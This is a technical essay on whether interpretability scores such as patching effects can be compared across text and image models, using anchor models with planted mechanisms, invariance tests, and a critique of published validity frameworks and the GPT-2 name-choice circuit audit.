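If an anchor's true value is unknown, researchers need evidence that the value is the same in both models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first writing the algorithm down. The paper defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

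Nobody can list all these networks, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They take a model and alter components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they check whether the model's activations are closer to those of its altered copy or to those of the other model. The distance between two sets of activations is the error that remains after predicting each from the other with a linear map. They make this comparison once from each model's side, repeat the pair of comparisons n times, and count the number s in which the altered copy was at least as close. The score, called congruity, is

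congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models use the same algorithm, the altered copy should be closer in about half the comparisons. With n = 10 there are 20 comparisons, so s is about 10 and congruity is about 1. Congruity falls to 0.5 if the copy is closer in 15 of the 20, and to 0 if it is closer in all of them.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on six hand-written programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two count them, and each has 100 variants. Congruity was high between variants of the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

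Sun and Toneva then tested models on completing a sentence with the right one of two names, a task for which earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier studies, but models in one family also share training data and a tokenizer, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. The hand-written programs are better evidence because Sun and Toneva knew which ones used the same algorithm.

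They also prove bounds that connect algorithms to activations. Let D be the distance between the two sets of implementations and d the distance between the two models' activations. Then

(d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

The bounds hold under several conditions:

- Both models do the same task, and their outputs differ by less than Δ.
- In each model, a linear map can convert between activations and output with an error below δ.
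- A small change in the circuit causes only a limited change in the activations, with L as the limit.
- The activations reveal the relevant parts of the circuit up to an error of ω.
- The first model's architecture can also implement the second interpretation.

κ measures how much the implementations of one interpretation can differ from one another. If κ₁ and κ₂ are both 0.5, even identical activations guarantee only that D is at most 1 plus the error terms. Similar activations are therefore weak evidence of a shared algorithm when the interpretation is so vague that very different networks satisfy it.

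The theory doesn't depend on the type of input, but all the experiments use text transformers. Applying it elsewhere carries a hidden risk, because the researcher needs to know which components lie outside the circuit and usually finds out by patching. If patching misses part of a circuit in Mamba, the altered copy will be damaged and its activations will move away from the original's. The other model will then look closer to the original, and congruity can rise even though the algorithms differ. High congruity across architectures is therefore more convincing if the altered copies still give the right answers.

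### Measuring effects on known and natural models

*Mechanistic Tomography* compares ways of estimating component effects, starting with models whose mechanism is known and ending with one where only the outputs are. It treats each experiment as one equation in a system,

y = Ax + w,

where x lists the unknown effects, each row of A records which components an experiment changed and by how much, y holds the measured changes in output, and w is everything that this sum misses. Ordinary patching changes one component per row. Changing several at once can save work. In a small transformer with 32 combinations of layer and position, 12 such experiments recovered nearly the same effects as patching all 32 (a correlation of 0.989), because four of them accounted for almost all of the total.

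Each method is tested on how well it predicts the effects of interventions not used to fit it. In the table, R² is the share of variation the method predicts. For Tracr, the method predicts a variable in the program instead of the effect of an intervention.

| Model | What is known | Simpler method, R² | Richer method, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, strong interventions | Effects measured one at a time | Gradients: 0.82 | Gradients times one constant: 0.96 |
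| Artificial system of 64 components | Every effect | Separate effects: below 0.5 | With pairs: almost 1 |
| Tracr program that detects "A, then B" | The program | Separate effects: about 0.5 | With pairs: 1 |
| GPT-2 Small, choosing between names | Likely roles of some heads | Separate effects: 0.75 | With one pair of groups: 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, refusing requests | Outputs only | Separate effects: 0.983 | With pairs: 0.984 |

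The constant in the first row works like a loading. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, and they overestimated the effect of large ones because the output levelled off. If outputs level off sooner in an image model than in a text model, the same gradient score will correspond to a smaller effect in the image model. Eight ordinary interventions were enough to estimate the constant fairly well, so researchers could estimate it separately for each model.

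The Tracr result depends on which variables the researcher uses to describe the network. For the same network, separate effects explained only half of the variation when the description used the inputs ("the previous token is A", "this token is B"), but all of it when the description included the variable in which the program stores its finished answer. So anchors in two architectures must also match in which variables the researcher measures.

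In GPT-2, a natural model, the separate effects of removing two groups of heads gave a misleading estimate of their combined effect. Removing the heads that copy the right name lowered that name's lead by 0.30, and removing the heads that suppress copied names raised it by 2.27. If these effects were independent, removing both groups would have raised the lead by 1.97, but it rose by only 0.14 because there was little left to suppress. In Qwen, measuring effects in pairs brought no detectable benefit. Good predictions don't show that the method found Qwen's mechanism, because no one knows what that mechanism is.

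### Building a pair of anchors

None of the collections above contains matching anchors for text and images, so researchers have to make their own. Based on the landmark question, they could train two copies of a small vision-language model, one to name a landmark's country from the landmark's written name and the other to name it from a photograph. They could use the training method of Gupta and colleagues to plant the same program in both.

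Dividing the landmarks into two sets makes the true value adjustable. The program sends the country through component A for the first set and through component B for the second. If the first set contains 25% of the landmarks, A's average contribution is 0.25 in both models. Other splits give anchors at other values, and components without a step give anchors at zero. During training, swaps should be only between landmarks in the same set, since otherwise neither component would carry an answer.

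Before using the pair, the researcher should check that the planting succeeded:

1. Both models answer new questions correctly, and about equally often.
2. On new inputs, swapping A or B changes the answer exactly as in the program, and swapping any other component changes nothing.
3. The result survives a different intervention, such as replacing components with their average activation.
4. The program can take over part of the work. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, alternate between steps of the network and steps of the program, and treat an interpretation as valid if this leaves the result unchanged.
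5. Models trained on the same answers without the planted program don't pass the second check, and several training runs with different seeds do.

The second check is a form of patching, so it can't also serve as the calibration. Swaps like those used in training will give 0.25 in both models because both were trained to produce that result. The researcher should calibrate the method exactly as the main study will use it, with the same corruption, window and output score. If blur gives 0.25 for photographs and noise gives 0.40 for names, the difference comes from the method.

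### Are planted mechanisms too easy to find?

The main objection is that artificial mechanisms may be easier to find than natural ones, and there is good evidence for this. Two language models could read Astra's Breakout network exactly, but that network uses only 4% of its weights, and those have a typical size of 10. An ordinarily trained network uses nearly all of its weights, with a typical size of 0.08. Circuits also seem to be harder to find in the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained than in the compiled originals, and Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often made behaviours harder to detect.

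Gupta and colleagues reply that a method which fails on their simple models will not succeed on large ones. This is reasonable for most methods, but the gradient-based search may be an exception, because its failure may be due to a side effect of how the simple models were trained that natural models don't have. Success on a simple model is even weaker evidence than failure, because a natural model's mechanism may be spread over many more components.

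If planting raises the scores of text and image models equally, the difference between them stays the same. But if planting makes the mechanism more compact in one group than in the other, the correction will be wrong for natural models. No anchor can rule this out, but researchers can plant the mechanism in several ways, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. If the gap between text and images is close to 0.2 for every kind of anchor, it probably applies to natural models as well. If the gap ranges from 0.05 to 0.35 across anchors, a gap of 0.2 between two natural models could come entirely from the method.

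## Running the invariance test on interpretability scores

A researcher with anchor models knows their true values, whereas psychologists have to infer their respondents' true values from the answers. Plotting scores against the known values therefore gives each group's slope and intercept directly, even when the construct has only one indicator.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher plants the same mechanism at five strengths in a text model and in an image model, then runs patching on all ten anchors using the main study's settings.

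| True contribution | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

In the main study, the researcher is looking for differences of 0.2 or more, so before scoring any anchor, they set an equivalence margin of 0.10, the largest gap they will tolerate between text and image scores at the same true value. The test then has six steps: assemble the scores, check that they have the same structure in both groups, compare slopes, compare zero points, look for deviant items, and decide.

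### Assembling the scores

Each row of the data should hold one measurement, along with its model, training run, group, construct, method and item. An item here is one kind of landmark question, such as questions about towers or about museums. Researchers who save only averages can't later find a deviant item or resample the items to see how much the result depends on them.

The prompts also have to be new. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* warns that scoring a circuit on the prompts researchers used to find it inflates its apparent reliability, because the search fitted the circuit to those prompts. In an invariance test, reusing prompts can also bias the comparison. If text circuits are scored on old prompts and image circuits on new ones, the text scores may be higher even when the true values are equal, and the gap will look like an effect of modality.

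### Checking the structure with several methods

Slopes are worth comparing only if the score reflects the same construct in both groups. Campbell and Fiske (1959) pointed out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every test score mixes the test's content with the testing method. Their multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations, separates the two.

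Here is a small invented matrix. The units are attention heads, and the two constructs are a head's contribution to answering questions about landmarks and its contribution to answering questions about colours. The two methods are patching and a score computed from the head's weights alone. Correlations for text are below the diagonal, and those for images are above it. The diagonal holds the reliabilities, which are the same for text and images.

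| | Patching: landmark | Patching: colour | Weights: landmark | Weights: colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching: landmark | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Patching: colour | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Weights: landmark | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Weights: colour | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

In text, the scores from patching and from weights correlate at 0.60 for landmarks and 0.55 for colours. Both correlations are higher than any between different constructs, as one would hope.

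In images, the two methods agree much less (0.35 and 0.30), while the patching scores for landmarks and colours correlate at 0.70. Correcting for unreliability changes 0.35 to 0.44 and 0.70 to 0.88, so noise doesn't explain the pattern. The same heads might really handle both kinds of question, but then the weights-based scores for landmarks and colours should also be strongly correlated, and they aren't (0.25). More likely, patching on images partly measures how well a head repairs a damaged picture, whatever the question. The researcher should then change the corruption, for instance by swapping photos instead of blurring them, and fill in the matrix again before going on. (The anchor scores above assume that this worked.)

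Comparing two versions of patching would have missed the problem. Scores from patching with blur and with noise could correlate at 0.8 in images because both methods give high scores to heads that repair pictures.

Campbell and Fiske set out four requirements. Scores for the same construct from different methods should correlate substantially. They should correlate more strongly than scores that share neither construct nor method, and more strongly than scores for different constructs from the same method. The constructs should also relate to one another in the same pattern for every method.

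Published tests often did badly. In one study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16.

#### What counts as a different method

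Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, filled in such a table for interpretability scores, using neurons and SAE features from Pythia-70M. Faithfulness scores measured how much the output changed when the researchers perturbed a concept, and readability scores measured how similar the words that go with the concept are. The faithfulness scores agreed with one another at about 0.5 on average and with readability at 0.0 to 0.3. (These are Kendall correlations, which run low. For normally distributed scores, 0.5 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.7.)

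Li and colleagues also found that faithfulness scores agreed more when they shared a perturbation or a way of measuring the output, so part of the 0.5 is due to shared method. The low correlations with readability are weaker evidence than they seem, because the faithfulness and readability scores differ in method as well as construct. The table has a better test within readability, where scores for a concept's input words and output words used the same kinds of similarity measure and still correlated below 0.15.

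*Construct Validity*, from the Mechanistic Validity project, gives a useful rule that methods count as independent when they share no major assumption. Patching and a classifier that reads the weights qualify, but setting activations to zero and setting them to their average do not, because both are interventions with the same weaknesses. By this rule, the faithfulness scores of Li and colleagues come from one family of methods. The project's own results show how much an independent method can matter. Patching and weight-based analysis identified largely the same components for choosing between names, with an estimated Jaccard index of 0.67. For subject-verb agreement, gradient-based patching shared almost no components with weight-based analysis.

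The project's formula for the matrix is weaker than its explanation. Under the explanation, two methods' scores for the same circuit should agree more than one method's scores for different circuits. The formula only requires them to agree more than scores that differ in both circuit and method, which Campbell and Fiske considered almost too obvious to state. The image half of the invented matrix passes the formula because 0.35 exceeds 0.20, even though patching clearly measures something else there. Mechanistic Validity's *F03 — Convergent Validity* compares methods within each task, so it fills only the cells for agreement about the same construct, and it acknowledges that this agreement could come from a shared bias.

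Language models used as judges are not independent methods either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At an average correlation of 0.77, three models give about as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2 independent models. If the errors of models judging SAE feature descriptions are similarly correlated, agreement from a second company's model adds little evidence to the first model's judgment.

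A structure that holds in one group can disappear in another. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to 37 language models acting as survey respondents. The subscales were designed to measure separate traits, but on average 67% of subscale pairs were statistically indistinguishable in the models' answers, compared with 4 of 12 pairs in people's answers.

More elaborate models can estimate the shares of construct and method directly. But Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the most faithful of these models often fails to converge, even on simulated data designed to suit it. They instead estimate each combination of construct and method from several indicators, which removes measurement error before they compare the correlations. They demonstrate this on data from 18,047 students, but with only a few hundred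 heads, the plain matrix with bootstrap intervals is more realistic.

### Comparing slopes and zero points

Fitting a straight line to each group's anchors gives

text score = 0.05 + 0.92 × true value,
image score = 0.20 + 0.40 × true value.

The slopes for text and images differ by 0.52, with a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.55, so metric invariance fails. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a true value of about 0.60 in text and 1.0 in images.

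Questionnaire studies usually stop there, because without equal slopes the difference between intercepts depends on the choice of zero. Anchors have a real zero, a component that contributes nothing, so the intercepts can still be compared. Relative to text scores, image scores are 0.15 too high at zero and 0.37 too low at a true value of 1.

The gap between two straight lines is largest at one end of the range, so checking both ends is enough. The usual equivalence test requires the 90% interval of the gap to lie entirely within the margin. The intervals here are 0.14 to 0.16 at zero and 0.36 to 0.39 at one, both well beyond the margin of 0.10.

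These intervals are narrow because the invented scores lie close to their lines. Real scores may not follow a line. If the image scores had been 0.20, 0.42, 0.55, 0.59 and 0.60, patching would barely distinguish true values above 0.75. An error of 0.01 in the score there would become an error of 0.25 in the true value, and fitting a different slope would not correct it.

#### Finding no difference and showing equality

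Suppose instead that the gap at some true value is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.06. The 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.17 and includes zero, so the gap is not significant in an ordinary test. The 90% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15, so the gap could still exceed the margin and the result is inconclusive.

Mechanistic Validity's Criterion M2 is a flawed test of invariance across prompt templates because it compares the templates' average scores and counts p > 0.05 as a pass. Elsewhere, Mechanistic Validity describes a hypothetical circuit with a faithfulness of 0.87 on one template and 0.61 on a paraphrase, and rightly calls such a score template-specific. But if the difference of 0.26 had a standard error of 0.15, p would be about 0.08 and the circuit would pass M2. Using fewer prompts makes it easier to pass because it increases the standard error.

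*Measurement Validity* instead proposes that scores on matched circuits should differ by no more than their standard deviation across seeds. Using a margin is an improvement, but this one is wider for less stable methods. A method whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.40 across seeds could pass with the gap of 0.37 found above. The margin should come from the smallest difference researchers want to interpret, as the 0.10 margin did.

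#### Subtracting a baseline

Full invariance testing is a lot of work, so Mechanistic Validity suggests subtracting each model's untrained baseline from its score and comparing what remains. This can remove a difference in intercepts but not one in slopes. In the example, subtracting the score of the zero anchor turns 0.97 into 0.92 in text and 0.60 into 0.40 in images, although the true value is 1 in both cases. Mechanistic Validity states on the same page that comparisons between models need at least metric invariance, which subtraction can't establish. An untrained network may also give the wrong zero, since an idle component in a trained network can score differently.

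### What a rank correlation can show

Mechanistic Validity's F07 appears to be the only published invariance procedure for circuits. It defines metric and scalar invariance in the usual way, but instead of testing for them, it scores a set of circuits under different conditions, such as different tasks or prompt distributions, and checks whether the circuits keep their rank order.

| Result | F07's interpretation |
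|---|---|
| Rank correlation above 0.9 | Strong invariance; comparisons between groups are valid |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Partial invariance; only comparisons of order are valid |
| Below 0.7 | Invariance violated |
| DIF on more than 20% of items | Substantial non-invariance |

The anchor scores rise with the true value in both groups, so their rank correlation is 1. F07 would call this strong invariance, even though a score of 0.6 corresponds to a true value of 0.60 in one group and 1.0 in the other. Ranks stay the same under any transformation that preserves order, so they contain no information about slopes or intercepts. When anchors are spaced this widely, almost any method that works at all will order them correctly.

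If patching scores for the same mechanisms have a high rank correlation between text and images, a researcher can use patching to pick the most important components within an image model. But the order is reliable only within a group. Suppose a text circuit scores 0.50 and an image circuit scores 0.45, and their true values are 0.49 and 0.63. The image circuit would contribute more despite its lower score.

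The rank test can also fail when the measurement is sound. Suppose circuit A has a faithfulness of 0.9 on the first task and 0.4 on the second, and circuit B has the reverse. The rank correlation is −1, which F07 would count as a violation. But each circuit may be specific to its own task, which *Construct Validity* treats as a good result. The paper's selectivity ratio is (0.9 − 0.4) / 0.9 = 0.56 for both circuits, which counts as strong task specificity. F07 is therefore a poor test across tasks unless there is reason to expect the true values to keep their order. It makes more sense across paraphrases of the same task.

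Measurement error also lowers the correlation. *Measurement Validity* accepts a reliability of 0.7. If scores have that reliability in both groups, the expected correlation is only about √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.7 even under perfect invariance, which is on the border between "partial" and "violated".

#### Ten circuits

Few studies have more than a handful of circuits to rank. With ten circuits and an observed correlation of 0.8, the standard formula for ordinary correlations gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95, which includes all three of F07's verdicts. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000) proposes a separate standard error for rank correlations, which widens the interval to about 0.24 to 0.96. Even an observed rank correlation of 0.95 would require nearly 50 circuits to put the lower end of the interval above 0.9.

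These formulas are approximate. Evans, who runs an online calculator for such intervals, warns that they perform poorly with fewer than 25 cases or with correlations above 0.9, and recommends a bootstrap when the raw data are available. F07's top category lies entirely above 0.9.

### Looking for deviant items

When slopes differ, the researcher should fit a separate line for each item. If the image slopes for towers, bridges, churches and museums all lie between 0.38 and 0.41, dropping one item would not help, and the cause is probably in the patching procedure. If three slopes were 0.92 and the slope for museums were 0.40, the average would be 0.79. The researcher could then drop museums, and the construct would become the contribution to questions about the other three kinds of landmark.

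Without anchors, a researcher can use a DIF test, which compares units with similar total scores. The Mantel–Haenszel method sorts units into bands by total score and compares the groups within each band. Suppose that in one band, patching restores the answer about museums for 30 of 40 text components and 20 of 40 image components. The odds are 3 to 1 for text and 1 to 1 for images, so the odds ratio is 3. The method pools the ratios from all bands and flags the item as behaving differently across the two groups if the pooled ratio is far from 1. This method requires yes-or-no outcomes. For continuous scores, a researcher can regress the item score on the total score, the group and their product.

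*Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* used the Mantel–Haenszel method because it is robust in small samples. One item functioned differently for trainee teachers and business students, and the researchers removed it.

Many items can differ between models at once. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had language models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as particular people. In five comparisons between models given the same demographic information, 17 to 22 items had significantly different loadings after correction for multiple testing. The differences went in both directions. Between Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek V4-Flash, for example, nine loadings were higher in one model and nine in the other, so an average over all items could have hidden most of the difference.

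Like the factor-analytic tests, DIF tests can miss a difference that all items share. If all image slopes are 0.40, matching on the total score pairs a text component whose true value is 0.6 with an image component whose true value is 1. Both score about 0.6 on every item, so the test flags nothing. If F07's DIF check matches circuits this way, it would miss the difference too, and the invented data could pass both parts of F07.

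### Few models, and related ones

A factor analysis that treats each model as one observation needs far more models than most studies have. Finch, French and Hernández Finch (2018), in *Comparison of Methods for Factor Invariance Testing of a 1-Factor Model*, note that most researchers studying invariance tests assumed groups of 100 or more. In their simulations of smaller groups, the standard estimation method worked well even when the construct was skewed. This is relevant to attention heads, because most contribute almost nothing and a few contribute a lot. But the simulated skew came only from the construct. The way patching scores are calculated can also skew them, for instance when a small denominator produces an effect of 5, and the study doesn't cover that case.

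Models also share ancestors and training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, with the same base architecture or of similar size, agree more often on wrong answers. A Llama model that accepts images and a text-only relative gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. Interpretability scores may therefore be correlated within a family too. If twenty models come from five families of four, and scores within a family correlate at 0.6, the twenty carry about as much information as 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.6) ≈ 7 independent models.

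#### Resampling items

Items are usually easier to add than models. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026), a study of how 24 language models process sentences that initially mislead the reader, resampled whole families of related sentences 1,000 times for each model. The researchers say their models are not a random sample. They treat the pooled result as typical of their own panel and always report how many models show the effect.

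An image-text comparison can use the same design by resampling landmarks and keeping all questions about one landmark together. The interval then shows how the result might change with other landmarks, but not with other models. Resampling the five anchors would give an unreliable interval. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) notes that with five cases, even a refined bootstrap interval at a nominal 95% level contains the true value only about 81 to 83% of the time.

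#### Shuffling labels

A permutation test estimates how large a difference between groups would arise if the group labels were irrelevant. Jorgensen (2017), in *Applying Permutation Tests and Multivariate Modification Indices to Configurally Invariant Models*, demonstrates it on nine ability tests taken by pupils at two schools. The factor model fitted badly, with a chi-square of 115.85 on 48 degrees of freedom, which would usually be read as a failure of configural invariance. Jorgensen then repeatedly reassigned pupils to schools at random, refitting the model and recording the fit each time. The model fitted about 19% of the shuffled datasets worse than the real one, so although the model was wrong, there was no evidence that it was wrong in different ways for the two schools.

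For interpretability scores, the researcher has to shuffle whatever is independent. Shuffling single heads between two networks would ignore their dependence on one another.

Small studies allow few possible shuffles. In the anchor example, the text and image scores can be swapped or left alone at each of the five true values, which gives 2⁵ = 32 arrangements. Four of them have a slope difference as large in absolute value as the real one, because reversing all the labels changes only its sign and swapping the middle pair doesn't change it. The p-value is therefore 4/32 = 0.125, even though the slopes are 0.92 and 0.40. The narrow interval calculated earlier relied on straight lines and normal errors. Without those assumptions, the permutation test needs more anchors. Two training runs for each true value and modality would give 6⁵ = 7,776 arrangements.

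### Cut-offs to leave behind

The cut-offs for CFI, RMSEA and SRMR come from simulated questionnaires and should not serve as pass marks for interpretability scores. Even within psychology, Jorgensen considers it unreasonable to expect any single cut-off to work across different models. With one score per anchor, there is also no factor model from which to calculate these indices. The convention that two invariant items are enough for partial invariance also comes from survey research. Two of four kinds of landmark question may behave alike because their photos come from the same collection.

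F07's limits of 0.9, 0.7 and 20% have even less support, since the page gives no simulation or data for them. Researchers can get limits for their own study by simulating it with the planned numbers of anchors, items and training runs and the error from the pilot. They first generate scores with equal slopes and intercepts and count how often the procedure wrongly finds a difference. Then they add a gap just beyond the margin and count how often it wrongly finds equality. If either error rate is too high, the planned study needs more data.

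### Deciding

If the structure differs between groups, the researcher stops the comparison. If the structure matches and the whole interval for the gap is within the margin at both ends of the range, the researcher can compare raw scores. If the interval crosses the margin, the researcher needs more anchors or items. If the gap is clearly too large but both lines are well estimated, the researcher can convert each score to the scale of true values. This conversion assumes that natural models follow the same lines as the anchors.

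The invented data call for conversion. Suppose a natural text model scores 0.6 and a natural image model 0.4. Their estimated true values are

(0.6 − 0.05) / 0.92 ≈ 0.60 and (0.4 − 0.20) / 0.40 = 0.50,

so half of the original gap of 0.2 came from the method. Conversion also magnifies errors, and more so where the slope is low. If both scores have a standard error of 0.03, the errors of the true values are about 0.03 in text and 0.08 in images. The remaining gap of 0.10 then has a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.26, before counting any error in the lines themselves. The raw scores had seemed to show a clear difference, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.28.

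## What to report and what each result allows one to claim

A reader can't convert the raw scores of the two models in the invented example to true contributions without more information. Several recent proposals set out what interpretability papers should report, but a paper could compare the raw scores and still meet the requirements of most of them.

### What the proposals require

The most demanding proposal is Mechanistic Validity, which divides the support for a claim about a circuit into five types of validity:

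- Construct: the claim names something coherent that evidence could refute.
- Measurement: the scores are reliable, calibrated and comparable.
- Internal: the components really produce the behaviour.
- External: the finding holds for other prompts, tasks and models.
- Interpretive: the conclusion goes no further than the evidence.

The *Dependency Order* in Mechanistic Validity requires researchers to work through these types in sequence. They should check that a measurement is sound before interpreting an intervention, and establish a result in one model before looking for it in others.

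Mechanistic Validity lists invariance as criterion M2, under measurement. If researchers haven't tested it, they can't claim under this framework that a mechanism generalises across architectures, and they must list the question as open. None of the other proposals has such a rule. To support the claim, Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E6 — Cross-Architecture Generalization* requires the mechanism to appear in a second model family (two sizes of GPT-2 count as one family), under a stated rule for matching components, and to match better than chance.

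The rule is better than its accompanying tests because none of them, including F07's rank correlation, compares slopes or zero points. One of the matching rules in E6 even compares directions in two models by cosine similarity without first aligning their activation spaces.

M2 also has little influence on the final grade. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* has five grades: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated and validated. To be graded "triangulated", a claim needs agreement between independent methods, and results from two model sizes can serve as evidence of robustness. The requirements for that grade don't mention M2, so a claim could reach it with evidence from two models even if nobody had tested whether the method measured the same thing in both.

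Lin and Liu want papers to state the assumptions that connect a measured effect to a causal claim. For activation patching, they list three: the chosen components include every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the output score reflects the property of interest. A paper would have to say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. It would also number its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

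Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to show the need for this. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had such a section, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text has one. This result therefore adds almost no evidence. The coders also agreed little on how far papers disclosed assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of an argument about assumptions. As they point out, the case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts.

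Their proposal doesn't require an invariance test, but it could show a reason to run one. The assumption about dormant pathways fails in Qwen3.5, where later attention layers compensated for a removed recurrent block, but it may hold in Granite, which had no such backup. Researchers should list the assumptions for each model they compare.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose that, instead of adopting a fixed standard, researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results on a shared platform and develop guidelines from them. They were motivated by two studies that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn a mathematical operation. A third study found both partly right but hard to compare because their methods differed. This difficulty is close to the problem of invariance, but the sample guidelines cover only practices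 such as using random baselines, testing several prompt distributions and reporting failures. For comparing models, the most useful part of the proposal may be software that traces what each claim depends on. If a later calibration found unequal slopes, the software could warn readers of every paper that had assumed equal ones.

The survey by Barez and colleagues recommends evaluating methods on five dimensions: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, stability, causal validity, and whether people can use the explanation. Stability covers seeds, settings and paraphrases but not architectures. One of its measures, for the effects s of the same intervention on several paraphrases, is

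consistency = 1 − Var(s) / E[s²].

Effects of 0.8 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.01 and a mean square of 0.5, so consistency is 0.98. If a second model gives 0.4 and 0.3 for the same true contributions, the variance and mean square are both a quarter as large, and consistency is again 0.98. Both models would pass, although the score's slope in the second is half that in the first.

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a three-step test called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Researchers first write down a prediction and test it on new models, then intervene on the mechanism with suitable controls, and finally test the claim under new conditions without changing any settings. Bugaud demonstrates the test on Elman networks, an early type of recurrent network, using a claim about state dimensions that don't vary with the input. On 300 new networks, the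 prediction scored 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5. In the last step, the claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale. The procedure rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses.

Keeping the settings fixed makes this a stricter test than ordinary replication, because a cut-off chosen on some networks has to work on others. But passing it doesn't establish equal slopes or zero points. If positive and negative cases score 0.9 and 0.1 in the first networks but 0.7 and 0.3 in the new ones, a cut-off of 0.5 works perfectly in both. The demonstration also used only one architecture.

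"Invariance" can refer to the mechanism or to the measurement. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, mean the mechanism when they advise researchers to look for whatever stays the same across seeds, tasks and model sizes. Researchers can observe this invariance only if the measurement is comparable too, since a change in the method's slope can make a constant mechanism appear to vary.

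| Proposal | Main requirement | Comparisons between models |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Validity | Evidence for five types of validity | Requires an invariance test, but its tests are too weak |
| Lin and Liu | Stated and tested causal assumptions | No requirement |
| Lan and colleagues | Continuous public review and shared guidelines | Encourages replication |
| Barez and colleagues | Results on five dimensions | Repetition across seeds, settings and paraphrases |
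| Bugaud | Prediction, intervention and transfer with fixed settings | Replication on new models |
| Hu and colleagues | Evidence for each step from observation to mechanism | Looks for stable mechanisms, without a test of the measurement |

### An audit of one circuit

*Mechanistic Validity* applied its criteria to the best-known circuit in a language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small picks the right name in sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of them. They found 26 attention heads that together detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it, and copy the remaining name. To test the circuit, they replaced the activity of all other heads with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names.

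Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* reports that the circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. The audit rates the claim as causally suggestive and close to mechanistically supported. It notes that the 87% has no confidence interval, and that a later study by Miller and colleagues got less than 50% when switching heads off in other ways. The circuit partially passes M2 because the result held when the two names swapped places. The audit lists evidence from other models as untested.

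That last entry is wrong. Wang and colleagues included a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 Medium and found partly different heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) then reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 Medium and found every type of head from the original, but one head behaved differently. In the small model, the heads that counteract the copying heads attend to all the names. The corresponding head in the larger model, which was the most important head in the paper's patching results, attends only to the repeated name and makes the model less likely to predict it.

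By Mechanistic Validity's own definition, the GPT-2 Medium result is evidence of robustness within a family, not of generalisation across architectures. Other studies have compared or examined different families. For example, Sun and Toneva found low congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found a bottleneck layer in Mamba. Neither study tested whether patching has the same slope and zero point in both models. It would be more accurate to report that the circuit recurs within GPT-2 with one notable difference, and that the evidence from other families points to different circuits. Mechanistic Validity's page on E6 describes the circuit as partially validated across models, which contradicts both the audit and this evidence.

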